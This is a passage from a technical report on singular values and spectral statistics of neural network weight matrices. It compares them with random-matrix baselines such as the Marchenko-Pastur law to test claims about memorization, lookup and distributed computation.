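# What the spectra of weight matrices reveal about learned mechanisms, measured against random matrices

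## Weight matrices, their singular values and the claims built on them

A neural network passes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a series of layers. The main step in most layers is to multiply an input vector x by a weight matrix W, a rectangular grid of numbers, to get Wx. Training adjusts the entries of these matrices, which end up holding nearly everything the network has learned. A large language model has billions of entries, too many to interpret one at a time, so researchers summarize each matrix with a few statistics. Many of these come from the matrix's singular values, non-negative numbers that measure how strongly it stretches each of its own input directions. Some researchers also interpret these numbers as signs of whether a network memorizes its training examples, looks answers up, or computes them in a way that spreads over many directions at once.

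An AI safety auditor who could recognize learned mechanisms in a model's weights would not have to guess which inputs trigger them. But random matrices also have singular values, which follow a predictable distribution, the Marchenko-Pastur law, when the matrices are large. An interpretation of a trained matrix is therefore meaningful only if a random matrix of the same shape would not support it equally well.

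### What a singular value is

The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9) and the vector (1, −1) to (3, −1). Both inputs have length √2, and the outputs have lengths √90 and √10, so W stretches the first input by a factor of √45, or about 6.71, and the second by √5, or about 2.24. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular outputs, and the stretch factors along those directions are its singular values, which for W are √45 and √5.

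In symbols, the singular value decomposition is W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are the special input directions, scaled to length one, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. S has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From right to left, Vᵀ measures how much of the input lies along each special direction, S scales each part by its singular value, and U sends the parts to their output directions. W is also a sum of matrices, with one term per singular value. In the example, the term for √45 has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the term for √5 has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They add up to W. An experimenter can therefore test what part of a spectrum does by removing some terms and running the network with the rest.

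The squares of the singular values, 45 and 5, add up to 50, which is also the sum of the squared entries of W. These squares are the eigenvalues of the matrix WᵀW, and "eigenvalues" below always refers to them. The spectrum of W is the full set of its singular values, or of these eigenvalues. It includes the information in S but not in U or V, so two matrices with the same spectrum can map the same input to very different outputs.

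### From a spectrum to a single number

The oldest summary is the rank, the number of nonzero singular values. It is of little use for a trained matrix, because even slight noise makes every singular value positive. The same problem arises in signal processing, and in 2007 Roy and Vetterli proposed a version that varies smoothly, in *The Effective Rank*. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares p₁, p₂, …. The effective rank is exp(H), where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy of the shares. It equals 1 when only one singular value is positive, and n when n of them are equal and the rest are zero. For the matrix above, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the effective rank is about 1.75.

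Other authors normalize the squared singular values. The shares in the example then become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank of the same matrix drops to 1.38. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) uses the singular values themselves, while Mechanistic Validity's *B02 — Effective Rank*, a page in an online guide to interpretability tests, uses the squares.

Three more statistics work from the eigenvalues:

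- The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one.
- The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It has a history in physics, where its reciprocal shows whether a wave spreads through a disordered material or stays trapped in one spot.
- Spectral concentration is the share of the total that the few largest eigenvalues hold.

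Comparing two spectra of ten singular values each shows where the statistics differ. In the first, all ten values are 1. In the second, one value is 10 and the other nine are 1.

| Statistic | Flat spectrum | Dominated spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 10 | 10 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 10 | 5.66 |
| Effective rank, from their squares | 10 | 1.59 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 1.19 |
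| Stable rank | 10 | 1.09 |
| Spectral concentration (largest value only) | 10% | 92% |

All the counts are equal for the flat spectrum. For the dominated one, the rank is still 10 while the other counts range from just over 1 to almost 6, so the choice of count can change which of two matrices appears simpler. For example, a matrix with three equal singular values and seven zeros scores 3 on every count in the table. It is simpler than the dominated matrix by the effective rank computed from singular values, but more complex by any of the three counts computed from their squares.

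The order of the last three counts follows from their definitions. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026) places them in one family of entropies, which differ in how much weight they give to the largest shares. The stable rank depends only on the largest share. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based count from the same shares. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), these two counts differ when many small eigenvalues together hold a good part of the total.

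The right count depends on its use. Andriianov's group wanted to know how far they could compress a language model by removing small singular values. Cutting at the effective rank (computed from singular values) preserved the model's quality, while cutting below it sharply reduced quality. The stable rank, by contrast, can be close to one while many directions are still active. The name alone doesn't reliably identify which count a paper uses. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), for example, uses "effective rank" for what this report calls the participation ratio.

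None of these numbers describes the shape of a distribution. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial on the same statistics for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) draws an ellipsoid that has an effective dimension of exactly 2 but extends along all three axes, unlike a flat disc. He also warns that the measure counts noise along with signal. A weight matrix that keeps much of its random initialization will score high for that reason alone.

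### Where a transformer multiplies its matrices

Current language models are transformers. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one vector for each token. Two kinds of layer, attention layers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), update these vectors. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLPs process it within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). The difference matters here because attention applies some of its matrices in succession, with no other operation between them.

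An attention layer consists of several heads, each with four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. For a token with vector xᵢ, the head computes a query W_Q xᵢ, and for every token xⱼ it can attend to, a key W_K xⱼ. The score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head averages the values W_V xⱼ with those weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to xᵢ. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the four matrices therefore act only as two products. The query-key product W_Qᵀ W_K determines how much weight each token gets, and the value-output product W_O W_V determines what each token contributes to the result.

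The architecture gives these products low rank. In GPT-2, a small language model that much of this research uses, the token vectors have 768 entries and each head's queries and keys have 64. The query-key product is therefore a 768-by-768 matrix with at most 64 nonzero singular values. Random weights would also give a rank of 64.

An MLP also has two matrices in a row, but a nonlinear function f acts on every entry of the vector between them, so the layer computes W₂ f(W₁x), not W₂W₁x. For example, let x be a single number, let W₁ turn it into the pair (x, −x), let f replace negative numbers with zero, and let W₂ add the two results. The network returns the absolute value of x, but the product W₂W₁ is zero, so its spectrum would suggest that the layer always outputs zero.

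### Why single attention matrices can mislead

For attention, analyzing the product W_QᵀW_K is more than a convenience, because W_Q and W_K can both change while every attention score stays the same. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, gives the product W_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K. The two middle factors cancel, leaving the original product. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states the symmetry in this form and extends it to heads that add constant terms to queries and keys.

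The spectra of the individual matrices do change. Suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, each with singular values 1 and 1, and let A multiply the first coordinate by 10. W_Q now has singular values 10 and 1, W_K has 1 and 0.1, and the stable rank of each has dropped from 2 to 1.01, but the head behaves exactly as before. A suitable A can give a full-rank W_Q any set of positive singular values. The same is true of the value-output pair, with BW_V and W_O B⁻¹ in place of W_V and W_O.

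*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a converse for layers in which several heads share one set of keys and values. If two settings of the weights compute the same function, they must have the same products, under mild conditions such as the matrices having full rank. The products therefore contain everything that can affect the layer's behaviour, and the separate matrices add only an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

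Many recent models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that this restricts how far one can mix the coordinates of queries and keys without changing the model's function. Scaling W_Q by a number c and W_K by 1/c still leaves the function unchanged, and the value-output pair is not restricted. Uniform scaling changes the norms but none of the statistics in the table, which depend only on shares. A milder version of the uneven stretch also remains possible, because multiplying both coordinates of a rotation plane by the same factor commutes with the rotation. The rotation also makes the query-key product depend on the distance between tokens, so W_Qᵀ W_K by itself describes only distance zero.

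Training does not pick A at random. In the eight public models that Kim checked, the factors needed to balance the paired matrices in size lay between 0.837 and 1.077, so none was far from balanced in overall size. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights a little at each training step, is one reason to expect this. Andriianov and colleagues recall a known result that penalizing the squared entries of two factors amounts to penalizing the sum of the singular values of their product. At the minimum, each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's. If training reached that minimum, the effective rank of W_Q computed from squared singular values would equal the effective rank of the product computed from singular values. Single matrices would then be informative, but only because of how the model was trained. Someone given a file of weights cannot count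 on that because, as Kim points out, standard compression tools routinely rescale paired matrices.

MLPs also have this problem. In the variant that the Llama family uses, the layer multiplies the output of a gate by a second projection of the input. Scaling one channel of that projection up and the matching column of the output matrix down changes both spectra but not the function. For an attention head, one can analyze the product of the matrices instead, but an MLP has no equivalent product.

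### Memorization, lookup and distributed computation

Memorization means fitting individual training examples without learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Researchers usually detect it from a network's behaviour. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (Shehper and Vaswani, 2026), which studies small arithmetic tasks, counts a network as having memorized when it gets more than 99% of its training examples right and fewer than half of the held-out ones. For language models, the word often means only the verbatim reproduction of training text, which *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) targets.

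A single matrix can perform lookup, which is computation that retrieves a stored value for each stored key. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a matrix W that stores facts, each pairing a key vector e with a value vector u. Retrieval succeeds if the correct u has the largest dot product with the vector W*e*. In distributed computation, many directions or units each contribute to many outputs.

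A single weight matrix can be a lookup table, use distributed storage and hold memorized facts. Let the keys be perpendicular vectors of length one, let the values be the same, and build W by adding up ueᵀ over all pairs of a key e and its value u. Multiplying W by a key returns its value exactly, so W is a lookup table. If the keys and values have no zero entries, every pair contributes to every entry of W, so the storage is distributed. Whether W has memorized depends on what the pairs stand for. If they match countries with capitals, no rule would have supplied the answers, and a country outside the table gets nothing useful. If they match each letter of the alphabet with the next, the table covers every possible case, so it never fails on new text. In both cases, the nonzero singular values are all 1, with one for each stored pair. Shuffling the capitals among the countries would not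 change them.

Some of the lookup in real models generalizes. Elhage et al. describe a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. The best it can do is approximate a table of how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and that table is useful on text the model has never seen.

### The claims to be tested

Four interpretations of spectra recur in the literature, not counting work that uses the tail exponent (how quickly the density of large eigenvalues falls off) to measure model quality.

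One interpretation of a low effective rank is that the network has found a compact rule. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that effective rank falls during training in networks that generalize well, across different architectures and tasks. Andriianov's group deliberately lowered the rank. With 60% of the training labels replaced at random, their method beat ordinary weight decay by up to 17.8 percentage points on clean test images of handwritten digits, and they suggest that low rank limits a network's capacity to memorize. However, *From the Loss Landscape* also attributes the falling rank to weight decay, which could be improving generalization in some other way.

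The claim that a high effective rank means memorization does not follow from the claim about low rank, since an untrained matrix has a high effective rank and has memorized nothing. Shehper and Vaswani report that networks which generalize tend to concentrate their computation on few directions, while overfitting ones spread it out. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a network trained on shuffled labels, where 76% of the eigenvalues lay outside the range expected of a random matrix, against 6.4% for real labels. But in the same comparison the memorizing network had the lower normalized effective rank, 0.47 against 0.61, so whether the evidence supports the claim depends on which statistic is used.

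Others treat a concentrated spectrum as a sign of a specialized mechanism. According to Mechanistic Validity's *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, an attention head with one clear job, such as copying the previous token, should have one or two dominant singular values, while a flatter spectrum suggests several jobs. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, measures the participation ratio of query-key products in several model families. It reports more concentration in larger models and interprets this as consistent with greater specialization, but does not check what the heads do.

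The remaining claim is that a random-looking spectrum means nothing was learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* uses random matrix theory as its "zero information hypothesis", treating agreement with the theory as evidence of randomness and deviation as evidence of learning. In *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained on few examples ended up with random-looking weights, but the paper interprets this as a sign of memorization, which is a kind of learning. Training could also rotate the singular vectors in U and V without changing the singular values, and no statistic of the spectrum would detect the change.

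## What random matrices look like: the baselines

A matrix of random numbers stretches some directions more than others. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives an example with ten independent variables of variance 1, each measured ten times. With unlimited data all ten eigenvalues would equal 1, but in a typical sample they range from 0.003 to 3.07. The largest is 41% of their sum, the stable rank is 2.4 and the participation ratio is 4.1. These figures come from pure noise, but someone who saw them in a trained matrix might conclude that a few directions account for most of its effect.

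### The Marchenko-Pastur law

For large matrices the spread is predictable. Let W have m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and let c = m/n. Suppose that the entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n. W has m singular values, and their squares average 1. (WᵀW also has n − m eigenvalues that are always zero, which the counts below leave out.) As m and n grow with c fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues approaches the curve

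f(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πcx), with λ₋ = (1 − √c)² and λ₊ = (1 + √c)².

The curve is zero outside the interval from λ₋ to λ₊. This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, proved in 1967. If the entries have variance σ² instead of 1/n, every eigenvalue scales by nσ² and the curve keeps its shape.

For a square matrix, c is 1 and the eigenvalues fill the interval from 0 to 4. The singular values range from 0 to 2, with density √(4 − s²)/π. For a matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns, the size of one head's query matrix in GPT-2, the eigenvalues lie between 0.51 and 1.66. Eigenvalues within the range expected from noise form the bulk, and those outside it are outliers.

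*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. The entries need not be Gaussian. Most networks satisfy these conditions before training, and *SETOL* (2025), a theory of heavy-tailed spectra, uses the law as its reference for that stage. Training breaks the independence because a gradient step on one example adds the outer product of an error vector and an input vector to W, which changes all the entries of a row together.

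The law also describes only the overall shape of the histogram. Ten outliers among 4,096 eigenvalues would hardly change it, so a good fit does not rule them out.

### How sharp the edge is

In a finite matrix the largest eigenvalue does not sit exactly at λ₊. It varies from one random draw to the next, and the Tracy-Widom distribution describes how. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, build the correction into their threshold. With entries of variance 1/n, it is

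(1 + √c)² + τ n^(−2/3) c^(−1/6) (1 + √c)^(4/3),

where τ is a percentile of the Tracy-Widom distribution. For real matrices that distribution has a mean of about −1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, and 1% of draws exceed 2.02. For a square matrix of size 4,096, the largest eigenvalue therefore passes 4.02 in only one draw in a hundred. For a square matrix of size 64, the same level is 4.32.

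El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, proved that the Tracy-Widom limit still holds when one dimension grows much faster than the other. El Karoui also found in simulations that the approximation is reasonable when one dimension is small, as it is in an attention head's matrices. For the 64-by-768 query matrix, the 1% level is 1.71, slightly above the edge of 1.66.

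The choice of percentile matters when there are many matrices to test. Nishikawa's group used the level that one noise matrix in ten exceeds. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so at that level about 14 of its query matrices would show an outlier before any training.

The Tracy-Widom correction fails when the entries are too heavy-tailed. Ding and Yang (2016) proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality* that it holds exactly when the probability of an entry larger than s standard deviations falls off faster than 1/s⁴. A rough estimate explains the fourth power. A square matrix of size n has n² entries, so if the tail falls off as 1/s^a, the largest entry is about n^(2/a) standard deviations. The largest singular value of the noise is about 2√n standard deviations, and a matrix always has a singular value at least as large as its largest entry. When a is below 4, n^(2/a) outgrows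 √n, so single entries create outlier singular values even though the entries are independent.

### What each statistic gives on noise

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the stable rank and participation ratio of a square noise matrix. The n eigenvalues average 1 and the largest is close to 4, so the stable rank is about n/4. The law has variance c, which is 1 for a square matrix, so the squared eigenvalues average 1 + c = 2 and the participation ratio is n²/(2n) = n/2.

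The effective rank computed from squared singular values has an older source in quantum physics. The state of two joined quantum systems can be written as an m × n matrix of complex numbers, with m ≤ n, and the entropy of the smaller system is the entropy of the matrix's normalized squared singular values. In *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, Page (1993) derived that this entropy averages about ln m − m/(2n) for a random state when m and n are large. In *Exact analytical relation between the entropy and the dominant eigenvalue*, Lin (2022) obtained the same result by integrating over the Marchenko-Pastur law, which is also the limit for real matrices. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, about m exp(−m/2n), or 0.61n for a square matrix.

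The effective rank can also be computed from the singular values themselves. Under the density √(4 − s²)/π, the average of s is 8/(3π), or 0.849, and the average of s ln s, divided by 0.849, is 0.053. The entropy is therefore ln n + ln 0.849 − 0.053 = ln n − 0.217, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 0.805n.

Lin also calculated the effect of adding one dominant eigenvalue to the noise. The last column below shows the result for a direction that accounts for 5% of the sum of the eigenvalues. That direction's singular value is about seven times the noise edge.

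| Statistic | Square noise of size n | n = 4,096 | n = 4,096, one direction with 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | n/4 | 1,024 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | n/2 | 2,048 | 340 |
| Effective rank, from squares | 0.61n | 2,484 | 2,050 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 0.805n | 3,297 | 3,275 |

The one added direction cuts the stable rank by 98% but the effective rank computed from singular values by less than 1%. So a report that training "reduced the effective dimension" of a matrix could mean that one direction grew or that thousands shrank, depending on the statistic used.

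Spectral concentration also needs a baseline. In a square noise matrix, the largest tenth of the singular values holds 31% of the total squared singular values, and the smaller half holds only 11%. Discarding the smaller half from an untrained matrix therefore keeps 89% of the total, so a similar figure for a trained matrix is not evidence of learned structure.

### The shape of the matrix changes the baseline

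For an m-by-n matrix with m no larger than n, noise gives these values, each as a fraction of m:

- 1/(1 + √c)² for the stable rank
- 1/(1 + c) for the participation ratio
- exp(−c/2) for the effective rank from squares

A layer that takes images of 784 pixels to 512 units has c = 0.65, and the three values are 0.31, 0.60 and 0.72. For a square matrix they are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. A normalized effective rank of 0.61 would therefore be normal for an untrained square matrix, but in the 784-by-512 layer it would be 15% below the value for a random matrix. Ranking a network's layers by this number without correcting for shape can order them by their proportions.

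Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found that a matrix's shape can bias methods that fit a tail exponent to each layer. Their example is the last layer of an image classifier, a 512-by-100 matrix. A random matrix of that shape has eigenvalues between 0.31 and 2.08 times the average, so the spectrum looks compact, and a method that takes heavy tails as a sign of good training may classify the layer as poorly trained. To correct for this, they cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of fixed proportions and pool the blocks' eigenvalues.

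They tested the correction by using the tail exponents to decide how many weights to delete from each layer of LLaMA-13B, a language model. When they deleted the smallest 70% of its weights, the correction lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 2,029 to 414, but the model was ruined in both cases. With a better deletion method, the correction lowered perplexity only from 13.29 to 13.06. The bias is real, but how much removing it helps in practice depends on the use.

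In some comparisons, trained spectra add nothing to what the matrices' dimensions already predict. *Neural Spectral Capacity* (2026) scores candidate subnetworks of a language model by the sum of ln(1 + σ²) over the singular values of their weight matrices. A version of the score that used only the matrices' dimensions and the Marchenko-Pastur formula selected the same 129 subnetworks as the version that used the trained singular values. The candidates differed in size, which made agreement more likely.

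### Products of two random matrices

The query-key product W_QᵀW_K needs its own baseline, because its entries are not independent even when the entries of both factors are. Let each factor have h rows and d columns, with c = h/d and entries of variance 1/d. The squares of the product's nonzero singular values are the nonzero eigenvalues of the h-by-h matrix AB, where A = W_QW_Qᵀ and B = W_KW_Kᵀ. The eigenvalues of A and of B each average 1, and their squares average 1 + c.

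Free probability, a theory of how the spectra of large independent random matrices combine, gives the same averages for AB. The eigenvalues still average 1, and their squares average (1 + c) + (1 + c) − 1 = 1 + 2c, so the normalized participation ratio is 1/(1 + 2c). GPT-2 has h = 64 and d = 768, so c is 1/12 and the ratio is 0.86. For one factor, the ratio is 1/(1 + c), or 0.92.

The same theory gives the upper edge as the smallest value of (1 + z)(1 + cz)²/z for positive z. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2cz² + cz − 1 = 0, so z = 2.21, and the edge is 2.04 times the average eigenvalue. With a single factor (1 + cz) in place of the square, the same steps give the single-matrix edge, (1 + √c)², or 1.66. In a product of random matrices with GPT-2's dimensions, about 8% of the nonzero eigenvalues lie between 1.66 and 2.04. Applying the single-matrix edge to an untrained head would therefore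 misidentify about five of its 64 directions as learned.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* confirms, in simulations at the same dimensions, that the product's spectrum extends past the single-matrix edge. It also reports that the largest nonzero eigenvalue is typically about four times the smallest in GPT-2's heads, and attributes this flatness to heads using nearly all their dimensions. The lower edge for a noise product is 0.38, so noise gives a ratio of 5.4 in the limit of large matrices and somewhat less at this size. Most heads' spectra are therefore about as flat as that of noise, or flatter.

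The same baseline strengthens the post's finding that larger models have more concentrated spectra. The Pythia language models range from a width of 512 with 64 dimensions per head to a width of 5,120 with 128, and the noise value rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over that range. Matrix shape alone would make the larger models look less concentrated, so it cannot explain the finding.

A spectral baseline is needed because a matrix's entries can look random when its singular values do not. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a companion post by the same author, simulated products of random matrices at a width of 1,000 and found that their entries are almost exactly Gaussian. But each product has only as many nonzero singular values as the head has dimensions, whereas a matrix of the same size with independent Gaussian entries would have 1,000. In the trained models, the entries of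 W_Q and W_K stayed close to Gaussian while those of their product developed heavy tails, so two factors can each look random even if their product does not.

### When a planted signal becomes visible

Suppose that training adds one direction to an n × n noise matrix X, whose entries are independent with variance 1/n. The new matrix is X + tuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors unrelated to X and t is the strength of the signal. The largest singular value stays at the noise edge until t reaches a critical value.

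Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered this threshold for sample covariance matrices, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, extended it to singular values and a broad class of noise. For square Gaussian noise the result is simple:

- If t is at most 1, the largest singular value tends to 2, as it would without the signal, and its singular vectors have no overlap with u or v.
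- If t is greater than 1, the largest singular value tends to t + 1/t. The squared overlap of its singular vector with u, and likewise with v, tends to 1 − 1/t².

At signal strength t = 0.9, the spectrum is indistinguishable from noise in the limit. At t = 1.5, an outlier appears at 1.5 + 0.67 = 2.17, and the squared overlap is 1 − 1/2.25 = 0.56. The outlier is 44% larger than the signal strength, and its direction is still far from exact. The formulas are accurate at moderate sizes. Nishikawa and colleagues planted signals of strength 3 and 2 in noise matrices as small as 100 by 200 and measured squared overlaps of 0.940 and 0.859, against theoretical values of 0.939 and 0.860.

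A signal below the threshold can still have a large effect on the right input. When the input is v, the matrix with t = 0.9 returns 0.9u plus a noise vector of length about 1. The squared length of the output is about 1.81, and 45% of it lies along u. An investigator who already knew v would notice this at once, but could not find it from the spectrum alone. In a matrix of size 4,096, such a signal typically changes each entry by about 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation.

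For an m-by-n matrix with c = m/n, the threshold falls to c^(1/4), and one direction is recovered more accurately than the other. In a 64-by-768 query matrix with noise of variance 1/768, a signal of strength 1 produces an outlier at 1.47, above the edge at 1.29. The squared overlap is 0.85 for the direction among the head's 64 query dimensions but only 0.46 for the direction among the 768 dimensions of the token vectors, which an investigator would use to find out which tokens the head responds to.

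To become visible in a model's activations, a signal must add more than σ²√c of variance along its direction, which agrees with the condition t > c^(1/4) above. The noise already contributes σ², so the total variance in that direction must exceed σ²(1 + √c). *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) mistakenly gives this total as the variance that the signal must add. The error does not affect the paper's compression method, which works from the fitted edge.

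The correction for shape that Hu and colleagues propose, which analyzes a matrix in blocks, can also weaken a signal. If a signal of strength t spreads evenly over a square matrix of size n, its strength in a block of size k is t√(k/n), relative to the block's own noise. In one of their tests on LLaMA-7B, a block size of 2,000 worked best for matrices whose smaller dimension is 4,096. In a square matrix of size 4,096, blocks of that size would reduce a signal of strength 1.4 to 0.98, just below the threshold.

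The threshold also depends on the type of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that there is no threshold if X is a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. A signal of strength 0.9 produces an outlier at 1.55. Gaussian noise hides a weak signal because the noise's singular values extend up to 2.

The theorem also assumes that the number of signals stays fixed as the matrix grows. A learned component that involves a constant fraction of all directions changes the bulk rather than producing a few outliers, so an outlier test may miss computation distributed in this way.

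### What each null model keeps and removes

A random matrix with independent entries is one of several possible null models. A null model should lack the property in question but otherwise resemble the trained matrix as closely as possible, so the right choice depends on the claim being tested.

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Marchenko-Pastur curve | Shape, one fitted scale | All other features of the weights | The scale comes from the trained spectrum |
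| The model's own initialization | Shape, the original random weights | Everything that training did | Often unavailable |
| Gaussian matrix of equal variance | Shape, overall size | Extreme entries, row and column scales, correlations | Learned weights inflate the variance |
| Shuffled entries | Shape, the exact set of values | Row and column scales, correlations | Extreme entries can still create outliers |
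| Network trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs, training procedure | The rule linking inputs to labels | It has learned something too |

The model's own initial weights are the most direct baseline for measuring what training changed. They include any special structure present at the start, such as orthogonal matrices, and they allow comparison of singular vectors as well as singular values. Published models rarely come with their initial weights. Anyone who knows the initialization method can draw new ones, which will have the right spectrum but not the original singular vectors.

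Gaussian matrices are the most flexible baseline. A researcher can draw a thousand pairs of factors with a head's dimensions, multiply each pair and compute any statistic on the products. This requires no formula, and the results include the scatter expected at finite size. For statistics based on shares, the only input needed is the shape of the factors.

Shuffling the entries tests only whether the arrangement of the weights matters, since it leaves their sizes unchanged. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) compares shuffled matrices with the Marchenko-Pastur edge plus a Tracy-Widom margin. It argues that the comparison is valid because the weights of well-trained models typically follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are light enough for the theory to apply. It also tests whether the singular vectors concentrate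 on a few coordinates, since those of a noise matrix spread over all of them. When some weights have grown very large, the shuffled matrix can still have outliers, which *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses as a sign of trouble in training.

Shuffling also erases differences in scale between rows, which alone can push eigenvalues past the edge. If half the rows of a square matrix with independent entries have variance 1.5/n and the other half 0.5/n, the average eigenvalue is still 1, but the upper edge moves from 4 to 4.68. The matrix would have a band of apparent outliers that its shuffled copy lacks, although neither has correlated entries. Shuffling within each row would preserve the row scales and avoid this mistake.

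None of these four baselines accounts for weight decay and other effects of training that occur whether or not the network learns a rule. If weight decay lowers the effective rank of every network, a trained matrix will differ from noise even when the network does not generalize. A network trained on shuffled labels with the same settings controls for these effects. Because that network has memorized its training set, comparing against it can separate rules from memorization but not learning from noise. An auditor who has only the weights cannot make this comparison, which requires the training data and a second training run.

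### Estimating the noise in a trained matrix

Counting outliers requires an estimate of the noise variance, but a trained matrix mixes noise with signal. The simplest estimate is the variance of all the entries. This includes whatever the network has learned, so strong signals raise the estimate and can hide weak ones. If a few strong directions hold 20% of the total squared entries of a square matrix, the estimate is 25% too high, and the edge for the singular values moves from 2 to 2.24. A weaker signal's strength t must then exceed 1.62, instead of 1, for its singular value t + 1/t to pass the edge.

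Fitting the Marchenko-Pastur curve to the bulk avoids that problem, but the number of signal values can then depend on how the curve is fitted. Nishikawa's group compared two methods in small image classifiers. One matches the middle 60% of the singular values to the values the law predicts for their ranks. The other smooths the whole histogram and fits the curve to it by least squares. In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the first method gave 226 signal values out of 1,024 and the second gave 260. In a layer of another network, the first method gave the higher count, 138 against 117. The two methods agreed much better on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, where they gave 51 and 47 for the same first layer.

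These were favourable cases because the researchers had chosen networks in which an earlier statistical test had rejected heavy-tailed spectra. The disagreement made little difference to compression, since both thresholds left one of the networks with 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it matters more for claims about how many directions a layer has learned.

A fit can also depend on a setting the analyst chooses. Working with activations rather than weights, Ettori uses a quantile of the observed eigenvalues as the initial noise variance, and reports that compression and accuracy both change with the quantile chosen. Quantiles near the median worked best. Someone compressing a model can use task accuracy to choose the quantile, but an auditor looking for an unknown mechanism has no such guide.

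The bulk can contain learned information even when the Marchenko-Pastur law fits it perfectly. If training added to W a component whose entries looked like independent random numbers with the same variance as the initial weights, the sum would follow the law exactly, with twice the variance. We would then count everything the network had learned as noise. The bulk of a real network can contain useful information too. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed the singular values inside the fitted range from a digit classifier, its test accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%.

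How well the law fits varies widely, even within one model. Berlyand and colleagues fitted it to matrices from a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. In one matrix, 99.73% of the spectrum lay in the fitted bulk and the fitting error was 0.01. In another, the bulk held 73% and the error was 0.74. They treat splitting a trained matrix into independent noise and a low-rank signal as a modelling device, not a description of the network. They use the fit to decide how heavily to prune each layer, without assuming that every direction below the edge is noise.

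## What theory predicts for rules, lookup tables and distributed computation

To interpret how the spectrum of a trained matrix differs from that of a random matrix, an analyst needs to know what spectrum each mechanism would produce. The simplest prediction is the number of directions a task requires.

### Counting directions

A trained matrix is its initial value plus a change, W = W₀ + Δ. If Δ has rank r, W can have at most r outliers, meaning singular values larger than the largest singular value of W₀. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* combines this fact with a guess about r. A layer that separates k classes only has to move its inputs along about k directions, so Δ can have rank about k. Random labels share no structure, so each of the N examples contributes almost independently to Δ, and its rank may grow to N or the width of the layer, whichever is smaller. We should therefore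 see around ten outliers in a network that has learned a ten-class rule and hundreds in one that has memorized its labels.

In the earlier comparison, the counts were 33 out of 512 for real digit labels and 389 out of 512 for shuffled ones. The paper attributes the excess over ten to interactions between layers. These counts come from the network's first layer, but the argument is about a narrower layer that the paper calls the bottleneck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also found that inner layers have much higher rank after training on random labels.

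The argument is informal, and both halves can fail. Some simple rules need a full-rank matrix. For example, the matrix that copies its input is the identity, whose singular values are all equal.

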